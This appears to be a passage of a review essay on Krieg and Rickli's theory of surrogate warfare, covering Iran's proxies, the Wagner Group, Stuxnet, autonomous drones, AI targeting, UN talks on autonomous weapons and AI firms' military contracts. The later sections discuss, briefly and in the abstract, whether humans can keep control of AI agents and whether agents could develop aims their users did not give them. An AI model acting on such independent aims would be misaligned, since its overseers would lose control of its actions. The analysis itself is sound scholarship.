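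Iran's policy of keeping its enemies at a distance is called forward defence. Vakil (2026), in *How Iran’s ‘forward defence’ became a strategic boomerang*, argues that it led to the very war Iran had long tried to avoid. Zimmt (2025), in *The Second Imposed War*, had already written of the "collapse of the proxy doctrine" after the fighting in June 2025, since Iran's proxy network did not stop Israel and the United States from striking Iran. NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* argues that Iran's deterrence failed because, although it retaliated repeatedly, its enemies came to believe that they could intercept or contain its attacks.

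New Lines Magazine's *The ‘Third Gulf War’ And Its Aftermath* describes the same history as forty years in which Iran's wars took place in the Arab world, and calls this the Islamic Republic's defining strategic achievement. The order of events supports this reading, since direct war broke out only when Iran's allied groups were already weak, as Ebrahim (2026) points out in *Iran’s allied militias prove their value in Tehran’s widening war*. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, told Daragahi that Israel had to defeat Hezbollah before it could go after Iran itself.

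The timing does not prove that the groups delayed a direct war, because other things also held Iran's enemies back. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan for much of the period, and the 2015 nuclear agreement made an attack on Iran less urgent for a few years. The Hamas attack set off the events that weakened the groups, but it also made Israel more willing to take risks, so it is hard to say which of these changes brought on the direct war. The case for delay is mostly conjecture for the 1990s and seems strongest for the years after 2006, when Hezbollah had fought Israel to a stalemate and was building up a very large stock of rockets.

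The two readings are less opposed than they sound, since a deterrent can work for twenty years and then fail. Reisinezhad argues something similar, that forward defence preserved Iran's security but eventually trapped the country. Hamas probably chose the moment without Tehran, and Iran suffered the consequences. This is the control trade-off at its most damaging, and it involved a part of the network on which Iran spent relatively little. Of the more than $1 billion a year in the State Department's estimate, perhaps $100 million went to all the Palestinian groups together.

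### Wagner as a test of control

Russia's best-known surrogate was the Wagner Group, nominally a private company under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In his 2016 preview, Krieg describes Russian aircraft giving cover to former special forces soldiers who worked as contractors in Syria. He observes that the surrogates in Syria and Iraq clashed with one another but had so far prevented a major direct fight between their patrons.

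In February 2018, Wagner fighters joined an attack on a position near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American aircraft and artillery killed many of them, with estimates of the Russian dead ranging from a few dozen to several hundred. Russian commanders had told the Americans that the attackers were not theirs, so neither government had to treat the battle as a clash between the two countries.

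Wagner sold protection to governments and warlords in African countries including the Central African Republic, Libya and Mali. UN investigators concluded that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the Malian village of Moura in March 2022. Prigozhin's own income from mining and other businesses made him less dependent on Moscow in Africa.

Russia depended much more on Wagner in Ukraine. The group recruited tens of thousands of convicts from Russian prisons and took Bakhmut in May 2023 with very heavy casualties. The Defence Ministry then ordered Wagner and similar formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 23 and 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove towards Moscow before he called them back. A few days later Vladimir Putin said that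 the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in one year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August.

Wagner revolted even though Moscow could watch and punish it and supplied its money and ammunition. Principal-agent theory predicts trouble when a patron cannot watch or punish its agent. The revolt came when the defence ministry tried to increase its control over Wagner, so taking back control can be as dangerous as giving it away. But the state won within a day and took over the useful parts of Wagner's operations. The ministry's new Africa Corps absorbed much of the African business, and Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali.

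Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026), in an investigation for the journalists' consortium Forbidden Stories, found that officers of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had taken charge of Prigozhin's old propaganda network, which its staff call "the Company". The Company has set up five offices abroad. In July 2024 it sent seven "Russian specialists" to La Paz to help the Bolivian president, Luis Arce, whom some Bolivians accused of staging a coup attempt against himself. This kind of control makes Russia's involvement harder to deny, because Moscow can hardly disown serving intelligence officers once somebody has named them.

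Even after the takeover, Russian officials handle such groups through an informal, layered and competitive system, Eginhards Volāns finds, according to the editor's introduction to the Irregular Warfare Center's *PRISM* (2026). The system is partly centralised and partly improvised.

### Recruits for sabotage in Europe

Volāns, Rauta and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on the role of non-state actors in Russian hybrid threats*, describe non-state actors as a staple of Russia's hybrid operations, which are hostile acts that mostly stop short of open war. For example, according to Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026), using hackers lets Moscow deny involvement, makes attacks harder to trace, and makes sanctions less likely to reach the state or its officials.

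Russia has also hired people in Europe to start fires. In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, a young Briton called Dylan Earl, had offered his services to Wagner over the messaging app Telegram, and in October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Russia risked little in this case. It lost no officer and needed no network in Britain, but it also had little control. His contact complained afterwards that Earl had set the fire without approval.

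Russian services have a stronger hold on people they can arrest. Politico obtained messages and recordings of conversations between a Russian it calls Ivan and two intelligence officers. The officers had detained him and made him choose between prison and informing on Kremlin opponents he knew, many of whom were already in exile. A stranger recruiting someone in London over Telegram cannot threaten them with prison, so he can only offer money and accept that amateurs will make mistakes and get caught.

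Arson and hacking fit Krieg's account of surrogates well because they disrupt an adversary and can influence its politics, and nobody expects them to capture anything.

### The invasion of Ukraine

In the interview Robert published on 27 October 2021, Krieg said that decision-makers in Russia, China and other countries, like those in the West, "don't want to launch major combat operations". Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with well over 100,000 of its own troops.

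Rickli had been more cautious, writing in a May 2021 essay for GCSP that "the Clausewitzian way of war will not disappear", because tensions between great powers were likely to rise. He was thinking chiefly of the United States and China, so he did not foresee the war either, but his statement, unlike Krieg's, is consistent with it.

According to Fox, who studies proxy war, Moscow planned a lightning strike on Kyiv and Kharkiv in which its proxies would play only a supporting role. When the strike failed and Western weapons reached Ukraine, Russia turned to a war of attrition, and Wagner and the forces it had raised in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, became central. Russia had reversed the usual order, sending its own army in first and relying heavily on surrogates only when its losses mounted.

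Surrogates did not relieve Russia of the burden of fighting in Ukraine. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) puts Russia's losses at around one million soldiers killed or severely injured in nearly four years. Although the Kremlin was willing to start a major war, it has tried to choose who bears these losses, apparently because it wants to spare most families. It called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, but since then it has relied mostly on convicts and highly paid volunteers. In late 2024 North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help retake Russia's Kursk region.

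One defence of Krieg is that Putin expected a short operation and got a long war by mistake. A leader can dislike major combat and still stumble into it, but trying to seize the capital of a country of some forty million people is itself major combat. A better defence is Krieg's remark to Robert that surrogates cannot deliver absolute victory and are poorly suited to taking and rebuilding territory. Russia had used separatists in the Donbas for eight years without gaining control over Kyiv's policy, and surrogates could not get Putin the country itself once he wanted it. Krieg's five factors are also consistent with the decision to invade, if Putin thought the matter urgent and the cost low. Krieg's mistake was to treat Russia's limited aims in the 2010s as a lasting preference.

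Wingo (2020) noticed the gap two years earlier, in a review of the book for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. He praised the Iran chapter but wished that Krieg and Rickli had also examined a peer competitor, a power that could match the United States. Iran is a convenient case for the theory because a state with a weak conventional army has few other ways to fight a stronger enemy. A chapter on Russia would have had to explain why a patron with a large army used surrogates in some wars but sent its own tanks into Georgia in 2008.

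### How common is surrogate warfare?

In 2016 Krieg wrote that surrogate warfare had become "the prevalent mode of war in the 21st century". The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the most widely used records of armed conflict, counts conflicts that involve at least one government and kill at least 25 people in a year. It counted 61 in 2024, the most since its series begins in 1946, and only a handful were between states. Karlén and colleagues reported that outside states have aided almost two-thirds of rebel groups since the Second World War, so Krieg's claim is plausible if "prevalent" means the most frequent. But that share covers the whole period, so it does not show that surrogate warfare is particular to this century.

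However, most of the more than 204,000 battle-related deaths the programme recorded in 2022 occurred in two wars, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Ethiopian government's war in Tigray. In Tigray, Ethiopia's own army did much of the fighting and Eritrea sent troops to help it. The programme's researchers also found that wars between states, and civil wars in which a foreign state sends troops to help rebels, were very rare between 1989 and 2010 and have become more common since. Direct force and support for surrogates have therefore been growing at the same time.

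No dataset counts surrogate warfare exactly as Krieg defines it. Uppsala's dataset on external support covers 1975 to 2017, so it ends before the invasion of Ukraine. It also records aid to warring parties, which a state may send without handing over any burden it would otherwise have carried itself. Western arms for Ukraine are hard to classify for this reason. Krieg's scheme allows a state to be a surrogate, and on a loose reading Ukraine is one, but it would be fighting for its survival whoever supplied its weapons.

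The definition also includes aircraft, which nearly every government at war uses, so surrogate warfare is almost certain to be prevalent by that definition. If the term covers only people and groups who fight in a patron's place, Krieg's claim that surrogate warfare is prevalent is correct when judged by the number of wars, but not for the deadliest ones.

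## Machines as surrogates and who answers for them

In late November 2009, international inspectors' cameras at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, showed workers carrying out crates of broken centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Krieg and Rickli recount at the start of their book that the malware Stuxnet had entered the plant on a USB stick and infected the Windows-based systems that controlled the machinery. It changed the speed of the rotors without the operators noticing, and the vibrations wrecked them. By late spring 2010 Iran had to replace more than 10 per cent of its centrifuges.

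Stuxnet was probably a joint American and Israeli project, though neither government has officially admitted it. Krieg and Rickli write that Stuxnet let both governments strike Iran's most protected nuclear site while denying involvement, and spared them the immense expense and political damage of a military operation. They credit it with a strategic effect because Iran had to spend time and resources on repairs. That effect may have been small. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Natanz, the site Stuxnet had targeted.

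Nobody steered Stuxnet from abroad, so its makers could not correct it once it was inside. It also spread to tens of thousands of other computers, many of them outside Iran, which is how security researchers found it. It did little damage to those computers because its destructive part ran only on controllers set up like those at Natanz. The makers relied on limits they had written beforehand instead of live supervision, and anyone who builds an autonomous weapon has to make a similar choice.

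### Can a machine be a surrogate?

Williams says Krieg and Rickli treat today's drones as a starting point for increasingly autonomous systems. The crew of a Predator drone sits thousands of kilometres away, watches the target on video and decides when to fire. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it. Its users choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, a definition the Harpy arguably already meets.

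All of these machines spare the patron's troops, so they meet Krieg and Rickli's definition of a surrogate. They fit less well with the other half of the theory, which holds that a patron loses some control when it hands over the burden of war. A militia may use the patron's rifles to pursue its own aims. A missile has no aims of its own, so although it may miss, it cannot change sides. A Predator arguably gives its patron more control than infantry would, because commanders can watch the same video as the crew and call off the strike. If the patron can hand over the burden without losing control, the machine looks like an ordinary weapon, and the theory adds little to our understanding of it.

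One possible reply is that autonomy brings the trade-off back. Rickli came close to this argument in his 2021 essay for GCSP, where he wrote that emerging technologies, above all autonomy in weapons, would help to create "true technological surrogates". The wording suggests that simpler machines are surrogates only in a weaker sense. According to Williams, the book argues that future systems may act at speeds that make meaningful human control increasingly redundant. Krieg went furthest in his 2021 interview with Robert, where he said that AI lets a patron delegate the decision itself: "You're not supplementing the human brain. You're substituting it." He also said that a patron always keeps some control over a human surrogate, whereas humans can no longer control AI. He wondered whether we would need machines to control the machines.

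Rickli's recent work is more measured. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) examine AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They separate autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, the degree to which a system can adapt in pursuit of goals in a complex environment. A system such as the Harpy, a fair example, can have autonomy without much agency. They describe current agents as an advance in "proxy agency" because people still set the broad goals and delegate to the machine to act for them. They also expect delegation to produce increasingly complex networks of agents.

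If that is right, Krieg overstated the case, because a patron that sets the goal keeps a good deal of control even when the machine chooses the means. The trade-off returns in a different form. A militia disobeys because it wants something else, so the patron can pay it more or threaten to back a rival. Neither works on a machine that misidentifies a target or follows its instructions in a way nobody foresaw, so the patron needs testing, narrow instructions and a way to switch the machine off. Principal-agent theory is therefore a poor guide to autonomous weapons, although it may become a better one if AI agents ever develop aims that their users did not give them.

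Propaganda bots are the least convincing case. Rickli's essay lists trolls and bots among the surrogates, and Krieg told Robert that drones continue an old trend and that the fundamentally new development is in information. States do use bots. In July 2024 the US Justice Department moved against 968 accounts on the social network X that it linked to a Russian bot farm, whose software created fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. But a bot replaces a clerk who writes posts, not an infantryman, so counting it as a surrogate requires a very broad idea of war. The patron also has full control over the bot, though not over the people who read its posts and pass them on.

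### What the machines do in practice

Most of the autonomy documented in Ukraine concerns the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot steers a small explosive drone by radio and marks a target on the screen, and software on board follows that target if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The exact gain is uncertain because this is a field estimate, but the motive for adding autonomy is clear. Both armies have also adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming and lets the pilot steer until impact, so autonomy is evidently only one way to get the reliable drones that soldiers want.

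Drones also fly in swarms. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* reports that swarms in operational use range from several to several dozen drones. In demonstrations away from the battlefield, a single soldier has operated more than 200. The larger figure is useful for marketing drones, but it is weak evidence of how a swarm would cope with jamming and enemy fire.

Observers disagree about whether a machine has already chosen and killed a person unaided. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had used this capability or killed anyone with it, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target. Campaigners cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine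 accountable’*, say that armies have already tested or used fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) more cautiously describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control, "albeit very remotely".

AI has made more difference to the choice of targets. According to BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*, the main American system, Maven, suggests coordinates and weapons and reportedly assesses the legal grounds for a strike before it presents options to a human operator. The American army tried it out in support of Ukraine, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* quotes an American general who called that war its "laboratory". BISI reports that the United States and Israel relied on AI to find and strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24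 hours of their attack on Iran in February 2026.

That works out at one target every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer to think about each one, since many work at once and planners had presumably picked many of the targets long before. There is better evidence of hurried approval from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person whom an AI system had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that its analysts verify each target independently. If the officers were right, humans formally made every decision but left most of the judgement to the machine. Krieg's claim that AI takes the place of human judgement fits this kind of case better than it fits the drones in Ukraine. Armies prized speed in the "kill chain", the steps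 from finding a target to striking it, long before they used AI, as a commentary from Newcastle University (March 2026) points out.

### How fast the tools spread

Rickli argued in his 2021 essay that these technologies spread quickly from states to armed groups and even individuals, because they are costly to develop but cheap to copy, and nobody can recall code after its release. His example was Islamic State, which fitted shop-bought drones with explosives in 2016 and 2017 and for a time challenged American control of low-altitude airspace. He also pointed to the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Armenia lost 47 per cent of its combat vehicles and 93 per cent of its artillery in six weeks to Azerbaijan, a small state with armed drones.

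Events since then have mostly borne him out. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build. The UN attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. But both sides in Sudan got their larger drones from foreign suppliers, and the Houthis got much of their drone technology from Iran. Armed groups may be able to copy code for free, but they still need suppliers for engines, warheads and spare parts, so patrons have been at least as important as leaks. Controls on this trade are weak. The Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from armed groups, but Università Cattolica (2026) notes that its drafters did not have AI weapons in mind.

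### Meaningful human control at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particularly harmful weapons. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, want binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The experts' draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), instead used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

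The difference is substantive. An ICRC (2026) working paper submitted in August supported specific measures to give that phrase content. It also backed a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Such limits are needed because, as ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) points out, the people who launch such a weapon will probably not know exactly who or what it will strike. Turkey read the text quite differently. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, probably in part because its wording allowed both readings.

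The member states then met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can stop a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that it blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. But campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

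On 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise under which experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The existing law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so NPR slightly overstated the gap when it concluded that the weapons will remain unregulated for at least two years. Russia argues that the existing law is enough, but there is no agreed rule on how much a human must decide.

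The United States is unlikely to supply one by itself. Krieg told Robert that Washington had once firmly insisted on keeping a human in the loop, but Pentagon policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require anyone to approve each shot. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Can a surrogate war be just?

Krieg and Rickli discuss the ethics of surrogates in their sixth chapter, "Toward a Just Surrogate War". Just war theory sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. According to Williams's account of the chapter, surrogate warfare has particular trouble meeting two of the conditions for going to war. The first is that war should be a last resort, but a government that bears less of the burden may resort to it sooner. The second is that a legitimate authority should wage the war, which is hard to maintain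 if the government subcontracts violence to escape accountability.

The condition of last resort concerns whether peaceful alternatives have been tried, so even a war that places little burden on a state can meet it. A lighter burden does, however, make war more tempting. The American survey experiments found that drones add little to public support, but leaders may be more easily tempted than voters. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, by contrast, argued in 2010 that if a war is just, a state has a duty to use drones when they protect its soldiers without making the fighting less just. On this view, the protection that drones give soldiers is a moral advantage, and leaders who use drones for unjust wars are at fault.

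The worry about authority applies much more to human surrogates. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not legally responsible for their atrocities because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. A patron can therefore reduce its legal responsibility by staying out of a militia's operations. It can't do the same with a machine, because a drone is not a legal person and its strikes are the acts of whoever sent it. The patron can only hope that nobody proves it was behind the attack, as with Stuxnet.

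Williams thinks this is probably the weakest chapter in the book. He finds its history of just war theory too crude and its treatment of the conditions for war "something of a checklist" of familiar problems. His deeper complaint is that Krieg and Rickli merely judge the new practice by the old conditions. He argues that ideas about just war have always changed along with war, so if surrogates are transforming war, they ought to change the ethics too. This seems fair, because the book argues that surrogates remove the citizen's sacrifice from war, and one would expect this to affect what makes an authority legitimate.

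Pattison (2026), in *Responding to unjust vis*, shows what a less one-sided approach might look like. The article belongs to *jus ad vim*, a newer branch of the field that concerns force short of war. Pattison observes that scholars in this branch have mostly asked when such force could be justified, although states often abuse it, as Russia did with the Wagner Group. Pattison instead asks which principles should govern how others respond. A checklist for the patron leaves out this practical problem. A government that retaliates may miss the party really to blame if it targets the surrogate, or start a larger war if it targets the patron.

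### Engineers and their employers

The book discusses responsibility within the chain of command, but Williams also names two remedies that it does not consider. The law of armed conflict might apply to the software engineers who build autonomous systems, and the culture of technology companies might act as a "soft" form of regulation.

The case for extending the law to engineers rests on a gap in responsibility. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that when an autonomous weapon commits an unlawful act, no single actor understands or controls its decision-making well enough to be legally culpable. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, disagrees about the commander, who she says "remains accountable" for the lawful use of force. Both could be right, because a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit has already done something wrong, while one who relied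 on careful tests and got a very unusual result may have committed no crime. Prosecuting the engineer would seldom close that gap, since war crimes usually require intent and knowledge, and an engineer who wrote part of a program years earlier had neither. A law covering engineers would mainly catch people who knowingly built a weapon for unlawful use, though it might lead others to keep better records.

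Williams illustrates the influence of company culture with an example from the book, Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google was one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise from its principles in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

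Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven, where it turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts, according to Vision of Humanity. BISI gives it a larger role and describes Maven as powered by Claude. But Anthropic refused to let the government use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, and Donald Trump ordered agencies to phase out its tools within six months. The administration moved to replace Claude with OpenAI's technology.

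So norms inside companies are real but easy to get around, because a government can punish the company that refuses and hire its competitor. They work best if most of the capable suppliers share them, and since 2018 the large American AI companies have moved away from them. The dispute is also relevant to whether machines avoid the control trade-off. The people who made Claude had aims of their own and put conditions on the Pentagon's use of it, much as a militia's leaders might, although Claude itself had not rebelled.
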